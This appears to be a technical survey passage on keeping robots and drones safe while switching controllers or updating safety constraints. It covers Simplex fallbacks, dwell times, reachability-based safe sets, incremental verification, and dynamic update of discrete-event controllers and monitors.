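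If the system delayed enforcing a tightening correction to space out its switches, it would keep running on a model that its operators know is wrong. It can instead delay the switch back to normal operation. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach in the decision module of a delivery robot. The fallback takes over as soon as a command fails the usual Simplex test, and the main controller returns only after a set dwell time and only if its next command passes that test. If the same fallback can obey corrections that arrive in the meantime, they need no further switches, and the system can install several at once when it returns to normal. This approach requires a stable fallback. If the fallback is unstable, V grows during the wait, and when corrections arrive fast enough, the theorem covers no possible switching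 schedule.

### A stable system can still break a constraint

A stable system can still swing widely before it settles. Suppose the constraint in the two-matrix example is that x₁ must stay between −2 and 2. The state is (0, 1.5) and system 1 is running, which would take x₁ no higher than about 0.45. If the controller instead switches to system 2 and never switches again, x₁ reaches about 4.5 within a twentieth of a second. A single switch meets every dwell-time condition, and the state eventually settles at zero, but x₁ breaks the constraint on the way.

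Jäger and colleagues' robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path because the pavement is about 2 metres wide. They observe that a robot can follow a path stably and still oscillate into an obstacle. They also call stability a necessary condition for safety, but this is too strong if safety means only staying out of the failure set. A robot that wanders a fenced yard forever, always braking before the fence, is safe in that sense even though it never settles anywhere.

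Safety under switching needs a condition on the state. For each controller q, let R_q be a set that the system never leaves while q is running and that contains no state forbidden by the constraint in force. If the system switches to q at time t, safety requires that

x(t) ∈ R_q.

The proof is the same induction as for Simplex, with a separate set for each controller. The condition requires no minimum time between switches. But it only confines the state to these sets, so the system could keep switching indefinitely without settling.

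For the constraint on x₁, system 1 has the invariant set V₁ ≤ 40 and system 2 has V₂ ≤ 4. At (0, 1.5), V₁ is 2.25 and V₂ is 22.5, so the state is inside the first set but outside the second. Since V₂ is never more than ten times V₁, system 2 can safely take over once V₁ has fallen to 0.4. At a decay rate of 2 per second, that takes at most 0.86 seconds from this state.

The same reasoning gives a dwell time for constraints. If controller p keeps V_p below c_p and controller q needs V_q to be below c_q, it is enough to run p for

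τ ≥ ln(μc_p/c_q)/λ

before switching to q. From the edge of system 1's set, this is 2.3 seconds, twice what stability requires. In the other direction it is zero, because system 2's whole set lies inside system 1's. The system has to respect this minimum at every switch, since one early switch can break the constraint even if the average is long.

Waiting before a switch is possible only while the current controller is still acceptable. Waiting can therefore protect the return to normal operation, but the switch into the fallback after a tightening correction usually cannot be delayed. If the state is outside the fallback's invariant set for the new constraint at the time of that switch, no dwell time will help.

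If an unstable interim mode has no useful invariant set, the designer has to limit how long it runs. If V starts at half its permitted maximum and can grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per second, the gap can last at most ln 2/0.2, or 3.5 seconds. The state must also be in the next controller's set when the gap ends. *Improved Dwell-times for Switched Nonlinear Systems using Memory Regression Extension* (2025) uses similar time limits for an observer, the software that estimates a system's state from sensor readings. The limits keep a Lyapunov function of the estimation errors between lower and upper bounds that the designer chooses.

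### Switching between barrier functions

A barrier function is a function that plays the role of h in a safety filter. As with Lyapunov functions, all controllers can share one or each can have its own. *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the trade-off. A common barrier function guarantees safety in every mode but tends to be conservative. Separate functions are less restrictive, but the proof must cover the switches between modes as well as each mode.

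*Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a switching rule for a filter with several barrier functions. The filter may switch from one function to another only in a state that both class as safe. It gives up the current function when the room for action falls to a low threshold, and the new function must meet a higher one. The gap between the thresholds acts as hysteresis. After a switch, the room for action takes some time to fall from the high threshold to the low one, so the filter does not switch rapidly back and forth.

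Installing a corrected h also switches the barrier function, and a solver that sends the filter several successive versions causes a switch each time. The requirement that both functions be non-negative is then stricter than necessary if the old h is negative only because it classified permitted floor as forbidden. In that case, the new h alone determines whether the state is safe.

The dwell-time derivation also assumes that all the Lyapunov functions are zero at the same state, which fails when controllers have different targets. If a fallback parks the robot by the wall while the normal controller drives it to the loading bay, then V for the fallback is zero at the wall but V for the normal controller is positive there, so no finite factor μ can relate the two. The robot has to travel the distance between the targets after each switch, however long it waited beforehand.

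*Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025) proves a version of this limit for a controller that changes which outputs it tracks. After an initial period, the state stays within a tube around the reference path. Longer dwell times make the tube narrower, but only down to a minimum width that depends on how inconsistent the references for the different outputs are. If that minimum exceeds the distance to the nearest forbidden state, slower switching cannot make the system safe. The designer would have to choose a fallback whose target is closer to the normal one, or move the target gradually.

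### Assumptions that learned controllers break

The dwell-time theorems require a Lyapunov function for each controller and known values of λ and μ. A neural network trained by trial and error normally has neither. Jäger and colleagues use reinforcement learning for their robot's main controller and a standard path-following method for the fallback. They base the dwell time for the return on the theory of stable switched systems. But they state that the learned controller has no stability guarantee and may destabilise the robot, so the theorems do not strictly apply.

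Treating the learned controller as an unstable mode does not solve this. In Zhai and colleagues' setting, the system spends most of its time in stable modes, whereas a Simplex system is supposed to spend most of its time under the unverified controller. With a decay rate of 0.5 per second and a growth rate of 0.2 per second, the theorem would allow the learned controller to run for at most 71 per cent of the time, even if the switches themselves had no destabilising effect. Nobody could be sure of that growth rate without verifying the network.

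Safety is easier to preserve than stability when controllers switch repeatedly, because the Simplex proof requires no assumptions about the advanced controller. A designer can therefore often prove that a learned controller stays within its constraints but not that it settles. Jäger and colleagues' simulations and early field tests suggest that a robot with such a controller can perform about as well as one with an established controller.

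Hespanha and Morse assume a family of controllers that all share a single decay rate. Each time a network is retrained, the family gains a new controller, so a bound measured for the old version may not hold for the new one. If the network has internal memory, replacing it may also change part of the state at the moment of the switch, while the derivation assumes that the state carries over unchanged.

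*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) considers the more tractable case of a linear system with unknown dynamics and controllers based on learned estimates. It derives a minimum number of time steps between switches, which again has the form of the logarithm of a mismatch factor divided by a decay rate. For example, suppose a switch can multiply the energy by 4 and the current controller removes at least 10 per cent of the energy per step. If the designer wants the energy to have halved by the time the next switch is complete, the system must wait 20 steps before switching. The guarantee relies on bounds that hold for every controller in the set, and each controller must stabilise the true system.

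Even with good bounds on the controllers, the theorems assume a limit on how often switches occur, and people do not space out their corrections to respect it. Someone who has just seen a robot make a mistake is likely to watch it more closely and may give five corrections in a few seconds. If the system switches to a fallback and back for each one, the ten switches could multiply the bound on V by about a million when μ is 4. If it stays in a stable fallback until the person has finished, it switches only twice and the factor is 16.

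## Recomputing the safe set so that partial results can be used

A system in a fallback normally stays there until its new safety model is ready, so a slow solver keeps it there longer. If the system could use the solver's partial results, it could leave the fallback sooner or act more sensibly in the meantime. In 1988, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for an algorithm that gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped, and a better one the longer it runs.

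Stopping a route planner early might only produce a longer route, but a safety solver that stops early may forbid safe states or class unsafe states as safe. The direction of the error often matters more than its size, because a system can act on an overcautious answer at once, while an overoptimistic one may lead it into the failure set.

### Checking a fallback before a deadline

A Simplex decision module accepts a command only if the baseline controller could still recover afterwards. For the pendulum, engineers computed the recoverable region in advance as an ellipsoid, whose shape leaves out many recoverable states. Mapping the region by simulation is impractical for larger systems. With 11 state variables and 100 values of each, it would take 317 million years at a millionth of a second per simulation, according to the slides *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time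 Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014).

The slides propose keeping the ellipsoid and adding a check during operation. The system may leave the ellipsoid if the check proves that the baseline would bring it back without violating a constraint. Once the system is back inside, the ellipsoid's certificate applies again, so the check has to cover only a short period.

The check draws a box around every state the system might be in, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. For each face of the box, the program finds the fastest rate at which any nearby state could move outward. It moves the face at that rate for a short time step, then repeats this from the new box. The system cannot get outside the boxes, because the program always assumes the fastest movement.

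Suppose a vehicle moving at 1 metre per second brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It stops after 1 second and half a metre. If the program covers that second in a single step, it has to allow for the starting speed throughout, so its box extends 1 metre ahead. With two steps, it allows for 1 metre per second in the first half-second and 0.5 in the next, which gives 0.75 metres. With n equal steps, the box extends

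(n + 1)/(2n) metres.

The program starts with large steps, then halves the step size and repeats the whole calculation until it runs out of time. If an obstacle is 0.6 metres ahead, passes with one, two and four steps can't rule out a collision, but a pass with eight steps can, because its box extends only 0.56 metres. If time runs out before that pass, the baseline takes over unnecessarily. If the obstacle is 0.4 metres ahead, the program never approves the command, which is correct because the vehicle would hit the obstacle.

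Every completed pass is therefore conservative. An incomplete pass proves nothing about the period it has not reached, so the program must finish at least one pass by the deadline. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* describes a version with a known running-time limit, which can be as low as 33 milliseconds on a small microprocessor. *Anytime Ellipsoidal Over-approximation of Forward Reach Sets of Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) provides the same kind of guarantee using ellipsoids instead of boxes.

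In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), the combined method made the region in which a pendulum's advanced controller could operate 227 per cent larger. The largest possible gain, estimated by simulation, was 247 per cent, so erring on the side of caution lost little of it in that case.

They can be much more restrictive in a confined space. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested the method on a model racing car with learned steering. Twenty times a second, the program had 25 milliseconds to predict the car's motion over the next second. Most of the physical track was less than a metre wide, and the program assumed that the steering would stay fixed for the whole second. It rejected so many commands that the learned controllers steered for only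 9 to 26 per cent of the time on average.

The car had no collisions in 80 runs on the physical track but 93 in 1,440 simulated runs. Predicting further ahead eliminated the 53 collisions that happened at the highest speed with controllers trained by imitation. The design also lacked two parts of the original safety argument. Nobody had verified its fallback controller, and the check did not require the car to end in a region known to be safe, so the car could avoid a collision for the next second and still end up where one was inevitable.

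This kind of check can incorporate some corrections quickly. The program compares its boxes with a list of obstacles, so an operator could add a new forbidden zone to the list and the next check, a twentieth of a second later, would include it. To keep the full guarantee, the designer would also have to ensure that the new zone does not overlap the ellipsoid the baseline returns to.

### Reusing the proof for an earlier neural network

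Engineers may respond to a correction by retraining a neural network, but a proof about the old network doesn't carry over to the retrained one. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) use the old proof to guide the new one.

The networks they verify consist mainly of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. To prove that an output never falls below some limit, an analyser calculates a lower bound on the output for a whole region of inputs. It approximates the units, so the bound may be too low to prove this. If so, the verifier picks a unit and considers separately the cases where its input is negative and where it is not. Within each case, the analyser can treat that unit exactly. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input whose output falls below the limit.

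In their worked example, a network with four such units must keep its output at −14 or above. The analyser's first bound is −21, which is too low to prove this. After four splits, the verifier has proved the rule in five cases and called the analyser nine times. If engineers then adjust the network's weights slightly, a fresh proof takes nine calls again. The verifier needs only five calls if it starts from the five final cases, and three if it also removes a split that helped little the first time. The remaining cases still cover every input, so the shorter proof is complete.

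On larger networks, the method was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The largest speed-up was 43-fold.

An unfinished proof of this kind establishes the rule for some cases and leaves the others undecided, so it is neither cautious nor optimistic. The network could break the rule in any undecided case. A single counterexample is enough to end the search early, because it shows that the rule doesn't always hold. While the proof is incomplete, the system can at least check each output as it appears and switch to a fallback if one breaks the rule, which is much easier than proving in advance that none ever will.

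Ugare and colleagues' method assumes that the network has changed but the rule has not. If a correction changes the rule instead, the verifier could still start from the old cases, because they cover every input regardless of the rule. The measured speed-ups do not show how much time this would save.

### Starting from the old safe set

A solver that computes a full safe set needs a way to reuse its previous solution. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, each pass updates the value at every state x by the rule

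hₖ₊₁(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of hₖ(x′)}.

Here ℓ(x) is the margin to failure at x, and x′ is the state a short time later if the controller takes action u and the disturbance is d. The new value is the best value the controller can guarantee one step later against the worst disturbance, capped at the present margin. The standard computation starts with h₀ = ℓ, while a warm start uses the old solution as h₀.

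Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, prove two theorems about this, both of which assume that the computation converges:

1. From any starting function, the final values are never higher than the true ones.
2. If the starting function is nowhere lower than the true value function, the final result is exact.

Both proofs use the fact that the update preserves order. If one function is nowhere higher than another, it stays that way after the solver updates both. The first pass caps the warm start at ℓ, so from then on its values can't exceed those of the standard computation, which converges to the true value function. This proves the first theorem. The update also leaves the true value function unchanged, so a warm start that begins above it can't fall below it. The warm start then stays between the true value function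 and the standard computation, so it must converge to the true value function, which proves the second theorem.

If the starting function is too low, the solver may return an overcautious answer. Herbert and colleagues found one contrived starting function that made the solver class every state as unsafe, though nearly all their tests gave the correct result.

The table shows how many passes the solver needed in each of their tests. The first four changes tighten the problem and the last four loosen it.

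| Change | Passes from scratch | Passes with a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Larger failure set | 115 | 109 |
| Weaker control | 124 | 111 |
| Stronger disturbances | 311 | 112 |
| Heavier quadcopter in stronger wind | 86 | 65 |
| Smaller failure set | 110 | 169 |
| Stronger control | 124 | 111 |
| Weaker disturbances | 110 | 213 |
| Lighter quadcopter in weaker wind | 50 | 48 |

Herbert and colleagues report that warm starting was 1.6 times as fast overall as the standard method and 6.2 times as fast as an untuned "discounted" method, which gradually reduces the influence of the starting function. The gain varied widely. Warm starting nearly tripled the speed when disturbances grew, but it hardly helped when the failure set grew, which is the change a new forbidden zone causes. Two of the loosening updates took longer than they would have from scratch. The slowdown matters less for safety,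 because the old safe set is still safe to use after a loosening update.

For the heavier quadcopter, which has ten state variables, the warm start reduced the computation from 3.7 to 2.8 hours. An aircraft that has just picked up a heavy package cannot wait that long, so it matters whether the intermediate results are usable.

### Why early results after a tightening update are optimistic

A tightening update lowers the true value at some states and never raises it. The old solution is therefore at least as high as the new one at every state, so the second theorem guarantees an exact final result. But by the same argument, every intermediate result is also at least as high as the true value, so it can classify unsafe states as safe until the computation finishes.

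Starting from scratch has the same flaw, because it begins from ℓ, under which every state outside the failure set counts as safe. But after a loosening update, every intermediate result of a warm start lies between the old solution and the new one, so the system can use any of them.

The wall example shows how long the optimism can last. Suppose the wall turns out to be 1 metre nearer than the map showed. A robot is really 0.9 metres from it, moving at 1 metre per second, and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, so the true value of h is −0.1. The old model gives 0.9. Once the solver has looked t seconds ahead, its estimate is

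h = 0.9 − (t − t²/4),

for t up to 2 seconds, when the robot would come to a stop. The part in brackets is the distance the robot travels in t seconds of full braking. After looking half a second ahead, the solver still gives h as 0.46, and after 1 second, 0.15. The estimate becomes negative only after 1.37 seconds and reaches the correct value at 2.

At a higher speed, a warm start begins closer to the correct values but may take just as long to converge. If the robot were moving at 2 metres per second, the standard starting function would overstate the margin by 4 metres and the old solution by only 1 metre. Both computations would still have to extend 4 seconds ahead to finish, because the robot takes that long to stop. This fits the small saving in the table for a larger failure set.

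### A guarantee with an expiry date

Even an optimistic intermediate result can guarantee safety for a limited time. Tonkens and colleagues point out that if a state still has h ≥ 0 after the solver has computed t seconds ahead, the controller can keep the system out of the failure set for at least t seconds from that state. This guaranteed time grows with each pass.

In their simulations of a ground robot, each pass looked another 0.1 seconds ahead, and the solver typically completed one to three passes per second. The certified time therefore grew by only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per second of computation, so looking 2 seconds ahead would take 7 to 20 seconds. The solver would need at least 4.5 seconds to determine that the robot near the wall was unsafe, but a robot coasting at 1 metre per second would hit the wall in 0.9 seconds.

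The certificate also expires as the robot moves. If the solver certifies a state for half a second, it extends its horizon by at most 0.15 seconds before that certificate expires, and by then the robot may have moved to a state that the newer result does not certify. To use the certificate properly, the filter would have to account for how h changes as the certified time runs down, but in these experiments it treated the latest h as if it were final.

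If each pass extends the horizon by 0.1 seconds, the solver would need to complete ten passes per second for the horizon to grow as fast as time elapses. Weekly and Bayen's graphics-processor solver is far faster than that on problems with three or four state variables, so the certificate's expiry may soon matter very little for systems of that size.

### Making sure that errors only shrink

The ordinary update can also spread an error. If the solver wrongly classes state B as safe and the robot can reach B from state A, the solver may raise the value of A because A seems to lead to safety. This can happen if the solver starts from a learned approximation, or if a new obstacle appears while the solver is still expanding the safe set after an earlier correction. It cannot happen when a single tightening update follows a finished solution, because the values then only fall.

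To prevent this, Tonkens and colleagues propose an algorithm that first shrinks the safe set and then expands it. After a tightening update, the solver caps h at the new margin to failure and applies the rule

hₖ₊₁(x) = min{hₖ(x), max over u of min over d of hₖ(x′)}.

Under this rule, a value can fall but never rise. When the values stop changing, the solver switches back to the ordinary rule, which can add safe states that the shrinking phase left out. If another tightening update arrives, the solver returns to the shrinking phase.

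The proof that false positives never increase treats the two phases separately. During shrinking, the set of states classed as safe can only lose members and the true safe set stays the same, so the solver can remove false positives but not create them. Once the values stop falling, every state on the edge of the set classed as safe has an action that keeps h from decreasing, so the set is control invariant. It also contains no failure states, so it lies inside the true safe set and has no false positives left.

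During expansion, the solver adds a state only if the system can reach the previous set from it without passing through a failure state. Once in that set, the system can stay safe forever, so the new state is safe too. By induction, the set remains free of false positives.

This theorem does not cover a robot that is already in a false positive state. It also assumes that nothing else changes after the correction. Tonkens and colleagues intend the algorithm for environments that change occasionally and then stay still for a while, because the shrinking phase might never finish if the environment kept changing.

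Their other algorithm, HJ-Patch, uses the same shrinking rule but applies it only where necessary. It keeps a list of states near the edge of the safe set whose values might be wrong. After a new obstacle appears, the list starts with only the states along the obstacle's border, but after the brakes weaken or the wind strengthens, it starts with the whole edge of the safe set. On each pass, the algorithm updates the values of the listed states and drops the states whose values have not fallen. If a state's value has fallen, it adds the neighbouring states near the edge, since the change may affect them. The algorithm finishes when the list is empty.

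Apart from grid errors, patching produces the largest control invariant set inside its starting set. After a tightening update of a finished solution, the starting set is the old safe set minus the newly forbidden states. The new safe set S′ lies inside this starting set, so patching produces S′. Patching is less suitable for loosening updates because it cannot add states. If someone removes an obstacle, the robot keeps avoiding the space around it.

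### Tests on ground robots and quadcopters

In the simulated tests, a ground robot discovered obstacles through a sensor with limited range. With HJ-Patch running on a CPU, the robot reached its goal safely in nine of ten runs. The standard warm-started update was fast enough on a GPU, but on the CPU it was too slow and the robot collided.

Two simpler approaches also led to collisions. Recomputing the safe set from scratch took too long, though it would have worked on a fast enough computer. Enforcing a separate constraint for each obstacle can fail however fast the computer is, as explained earlier.

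In another simulation, a quadcopter had to reach a goal behind an obstacle while staying in space its camera had already seen. One version, whose fixed backup manoeuvre was to stop and hover, stayed safe but got stuck in front of the obstacle. Another version updated its safe set, adding free space as it came into view, and found a route over the top. These updates loosened the constraint, which let the quadcopter finish its task.

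On physical robots, with a faster graphics processor, the solver typically completed two to five passes per second. Three seconds into one test run, the team toppled a block across a ground robot's path. The updating robot backed away and found another route, while a robot that kept its original map drove into the block. The results were consistent across five trials.

The solver completed its update in under 2 seconds when the quadcopter discovered the hidden obstacle described earlier. At five passes per second, that is at most about ten passes, so the update covered only about a second of future motion. This was enough for an agile quadcopter and one new obstacle, but a vehicle that takes 5 seconds to stop would need about 50 passes, or 10 seconds at the same rate.

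The fan experiment used the algorithm that first shrinks the safe set. Uneven wind from the fan, which the model did not capture, may have caused the one failure in ten flights. The team had measured the wind at different fan speeds beforehand, so the quadcopter only had to detect the wind and look up its strength. A drone in unfamiliar wind would need more time to learn how strong the disturbance could be.

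### Retreating to a safer part of the old safe set

The system can avoid depending on optimistic intermediate results if it finds a part of the old safe set that is still safe. A finished value function contains a series of safe sets, which makes this fairly easy. For any c ≥ 0, the states with h(x) ≥ c form a control invariant set, because h(x) is the smallest margin to failure the system will ever have from x under the best control. If that margin never falls below c, every state along that trajectory also has a value of at least c.

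With c = 1, the robot approaching a wall must keep enough distance to stop at least 1 metre from it. The filter can enforce this larger margin during the gap by replacing h with h − c.

When a correction adds a new failure set F, choosing c higher than the value of h at every state in F ensures that the set where h(x) ≥ c contains no state in F. This set also contains none of the previously forbidden states and is control invariant, so it lies inside the new safe set S′. The system can stay there without violating the new constraint, however long the solver takes to find the rest of S′. The program can choose c by looking up the old values of h on F and taking a number above the highest, which is much quicker than recomputing h.

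This works best when the new constraint lies next to an old one. If the wall is 1 metre nearer than expected, the highest old value in the newly forbidden space is 1. Setting c to 1 gives exactly the new safe set, so the robot gives up no safe states by retreating to it.

A floor mat is harder. Suppose a mat extends 0.8 metres from one wall of a room 5 metres square, and the robot can stand still. With c just above 0.8, the robot has to keep that distance, plus its stopping distance, from every wall. When moving slowly, it can still use a central area about 3.4 metres square, but it can't go through a doorway 1 metre wide, because the middle of the doorway is only half a metre from each side. If the mat were in the centre of the room, h would be highest on the mat, so any c that excluded the mat would exclude the rest of the room too.

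A smaller c is sometimes enough. If the mat is in the middle of the next room, setting c just above 0.5 closes the doorway and splits the set in two. The robot moves continuously, so it can't get from one part to the other without leaving the set. The part in its own room contains no mat, so the robot can use all of it while the solver works.

In either case, the robot must already be in the smaller set when the correction arrives, or get there safely. The old controller guarantees only that h need not fall. As in the earlier braking example, a robot too close to a wall has to stop and reverse before its margin can grow.

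A change in the wind requires a different test because it may push the system out of a set that was control invariant under the old assumptions, even though it adds no failure states. The set h(x) ≥ c remains control invariant if the old limits on the wind still hold everywhere inside it. The system can therefore retreat to this set if the unexpected wind affects only states where h(x) < c.

*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) tested this stopgap on a simulated quadcopter that was learning to follow an up-and-down path and had to stay between 0.35 and 2.8 metres above the floor. Its safety model assumed that disturbances could accelerate it by no more than 0.3 metres per second squared. The team then simulated a fan on the floor, whose average effect was ten times that limit near the ground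 and faded with height.

When the quadcopter measured a disturbance outside the expected range, it retreated to a higher level set of h. It stayed there while it collected data, fitted a statistical model of the wind and updated the safe set. The update took 0.71 seconds with a warm start and 2.43 seconds from scratch. The warm start did little to shorten the total wait, because collecting data and fitting the wind model took most of that time. As with the drone that dodged balls, a faster solver helps only if the solver accounts for much of the delay.

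According to the new model, the fan was pushing the quadcopter away from the floor, so the quadcopter could safely fly low again. In hindsight, the retreat was unnecessary. A downward wind would have been a harder test, because the quadcopter met the disturbance near the floor and would have had to climb against the wind with little margin.

The team also simulated a quadcopter with ten state variables, far too many for a single grid. They split its model into two parts with four variables each and one with two, which works only when a system's parts are sufficiently independent. In a separate timing test, recomputing all three parts took 3.1 hours. A warm start cut the time to 22 minutes, and solving the problem on a coarse grid before refining it cut the time to 2 minutes.

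In the simulated flight, the quadcopter was following a figure of eight when wind began to blow in one corner of the room. It kept to a smaller region until the new safe set was ready, then resumed its route as closely as the wind allowed. Updates to the safe set took an average of 206.6 seconds, which would be far too long for a system that relied on a certificate lasting a second or two. The quadcopter could wait in the smaller region for as long as necessary, provided that the wind there stayed within the old limits and its battery lasted.

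## Replacing old rules with new ones in a running system

A safe set describes which states a system may be in, but many rules concern the order of events. A drone may have to photograph a site before it lands, or a pump may have to stop after a sensor detects methane. Whether an action breaks such a rule depends on what has already happened. If the rule changes during operation, the designer has to decide what happens to anything the system started under the old one.

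Engineers usually model such a system as a finite set of situations, with events that lead from one to another. The controller can trigger some events, such as taking off, but not others, such as a motor failure. Given the model and the rules, synthesis software searches for a controller that obeys the rules whichever uncontrollable events occur. Some rules are safety rules, such as "never enter this zone", which a system breaks at a definite moment. Others are liveness rules, such as "keep visiting both ends of the field", which require something to happen eventually, so no finite record of events can prove that a system has broken one.

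### The dynamic controller update problem

Simplex lets engineers replace a controller while the rules stay the same. Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues (2016), in *Assured and correct dynamic update of controllers*, study how to replace the rules as well. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) also covers updates that change the system's components. The problem involves four events:

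- **hotSwap:** the new controller replaces the old one.
- **stopOld:** the old rules stop applying.
- **startNew:** the new rules start applying.
- **reconfig:** the system changes its components, for example by loading software for a new sensor.

The new controller decides when the last three events happen, but not when hotSwap does. It must enforce the old rules until stopOld and the new ones from startNew on. After hotSwap, the other three events must all eventually happen, so the controller can't put off the update forever. The designer also supplies a transition requirement, which is a rule about the order of these events and what the system may do between them.

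*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) applies the method to drones. A drone's state when the software finishes synthesizing the new controller cannot be predicted, so the new controller needs a plan for every state the old one might be in. Suppose a delivery drone is flying to a depot when its delivery rules change. It will still have its packages if synthesis finishes before it arrives, but will have dropped them off if synthesis finishes later. The solution therefore includes a function that looks up the old controller's state at the swap and chooses a matching starting state for the new one.

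The original method covered only safety rules. Zudaire and colleagues extended it to liveness rules, because most drone missions include some. In their version, the old liveness rules lapse at hotSwap unless the transition requirement preserves them, so a drone might never deliver a package it had already collected. *Dynamic Update for Synthesized GR(1) Controllers* solves a similar problem by computing a "bridge-controller" that moves the system from one specification to the other. The solution is complete, meaning it finds a safe update whenever one exists.

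### Three transition requirements for one drone

Suppose a drone patrols a strip of land divided into west, middle and east areas, and can fly only between neighbouring areas. The old rule keeps it out of the east, where a crew is working. The crew is about to move to the west, so the operator wants the drone to stay out of there instead. The new controller takes over while the drone is in the west.

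The standard transition requirement is that the old or the new rules are always in force:

always (old rules not yet stopped, or new rules already started).

This means startNew must come before stopOld. The drone can't start the new rule in the west, because it would break that rule immediately. It flies to the middle under the old rule, starts the new rule, drops the old one and can then go east. Both rules apply for an instant, so the requirement can be met only if the drone can reach a state that both allow. The requirement also sets no deadline, so the drone could stay in the west for a long time as long as it eventually started the new rule.

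If the crew needs time to leave the east area, the operator can require both rules to stay in force until the crew confirms that it has left. Until then, the drone waits in the middle, which protects both areas but interrupts the patrol. The synthesis software can guarantee that the update will finish only on the assumption that the crew will eventually confirm.

Now suppose there is no middle area. Wherever the drone is, it breaks either the old rule or the new one, so neither of these requirements has a solution. Zudaire and colleagues describe such a case on a grid two cells wide and three cells long, where the old rule forbids the right-hand column and the new rule forbids the left. They allow a period in which neither rule applies, but the drone must spend it in the two bottom cells. It flies to the bottom left under the old rule, drops that rule, crosses to the bottom right and starts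 following the new rule.

The transition requirement limits where the drone can go between stopOld and startNew, but not how long that period lasts. A designer could limit its length by allowing only one move, which is just enough for the crossing. Without any transition requirement, the controller could drop the old rule at once and fly over the crew before adopting the new one.

The team tested a similar conflict with a real quadcopter flying 1.5 metres above the ground. This time, the transition requirement was only that the drone avoid local obstacles. The new controller dropped the old no-fly zone while the drone was inside the new one, and started enforcing the new zone only after the drone had left it. The flight met its specification, but would not have protected people in either zone between those two steps.

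### Steering the system to a state where it can switch

Even if the old and new rules are compatible, the system may be in the wrong state to switch. In another of Zudaire and colleagues' examples, a drone is carrying two packages to a depot where it is due to collect a third. The new rules change the packages' destinations, so the drone is no longer allowed to leave the first two at the depot. They also forbid it to carry three at once. The new controller therefore keeps following the old rules until the drone has dropped off the two packages and picked up the third, and then switches to the new rules.

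*Automatic Reconfiguration of Untimed Discrete-Event Systems* (Macktoobian and Wonham, 2022) gives an algorithm that tests whether a system can reach a state where new rules can replace the old ones. The algorithm works backwards from that state and accepts a step only if the controller can force it, for instance by disabling every competing event. If the search reaches the system's current state, it has found a route from there to the state where the rules can be replaced.

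In their example, a small factory has to switch from one storage buffer to another while one of its two machines is broken. The shortest sequence has six steps: the factory repairs the machine, which then takes three workpieces out of the old buffer one at a time, finishing each of the first two before taking the next. The model doesn't include how long each step takes, so the sequence shows that the switch is possible but not how long it will take.

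### How long synthesis takes

Nahabedian and colleagues tested their method on seven case studies. Zudaire and colleagues report the following times for drone missions, two of which they flew with a real quadcopter.

| Change of mission | Aircraft | Locations in the model | Synthesis of first controller | Synthesis of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patrol areas and no-fly zones | Real quadcopter | 163 | 0.5 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
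| Smaller area to map, to save battery | Simulated plane | 1,251 | 0.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| From fire lookout to a close survey of one area | Simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 0.3 seconds | 36.8 seconds |
| From high patrol to a low search for red objects | Real quadcopter | 48 | 0.4 seconds | 15 seconds |

The updates took about 4 to 120 times as long as the original controllers, probably because an update has to handle both sets of rules and every possible handover between them. The number of locations predicts the time poorly because the mapping and fire missions used a more compact model, which represents one location at a time and so stays the same size however many there are.

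A laptop on the ground ran the synthesis while each drone continued its old mission. Until hotSwap, the only guarantee is that the drone obeys the old rules. At 5 metres per second, a drone would fly 184 metres during the longest synthesis. If the new rule is urgent, the operator therefore needs an interim policy, such as hovering somewhere that both sets of rules allow.

### What a monitor should remember

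A monitor for rules about events must keep some record of the past. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) uses a network of medical sensors as an example. When the central unit requests data, the thermometer and then the pulse sensor must reply within 2 seconds. The monitor is a small automaton whose current state records which reply is due, if any.

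If someone adds a glucose sensor to the rule after the thermometer has sent its reading, a restarted monitor might require a second temperature reading. Carwehl and colleagues instead edit the automaton and keep its current state. The pending request then needs a glucose reading too, but the temperature reading still counts. If the change removes the sensor the monitor is waiting for, the monitor moves on to the next one. An obligation that began under the old rule therefore remains, but the monitor checks it against the new rule.

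This can cause an immediate violation when a deadline changes. Suppose a request to the thermometer has been pending for 1.5 seconds when someone cuts the limit from 2 seconds to 1. The edited monitor reports a violation at once, although the thermometer was still within the old limit. Restarting the clock would give the thermometer another second, or 2.5 in total, which is longer than either rule allows. A designer could also keep the 2-second limit for pending requests and apply the shorter one only to later requests. That avoids the alarm, but the alarm is useful if the limit was cut because slow replies are dangerous.

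The software puts the rule change in the same queue as the sensor readings, so the monitor applies the old rule to everything ahead of the change and the new rule to everything behind it. On a small microcontroller, editing the monitor was more than five times as fast as replacing it. The monitor classified all 180 test sequences correctly, though the rule never changed during a sequence.

*Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Gundana and Kress-Gazit, 2023) describes a way for a user to change the rules that a robot's controller enforces, whereas a monitor only reports violations. The user can change a condition or a time limit, or add a rule. Joining the new rule to the specification with "and" tightens it, while joining it with "or" loosens it. An added rule doesn't apply to earlier events. If a user adds "after an alarm, reach the exit within 15 seconds"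 just after an alarm has stopped, the rule applies only from the next alarm.

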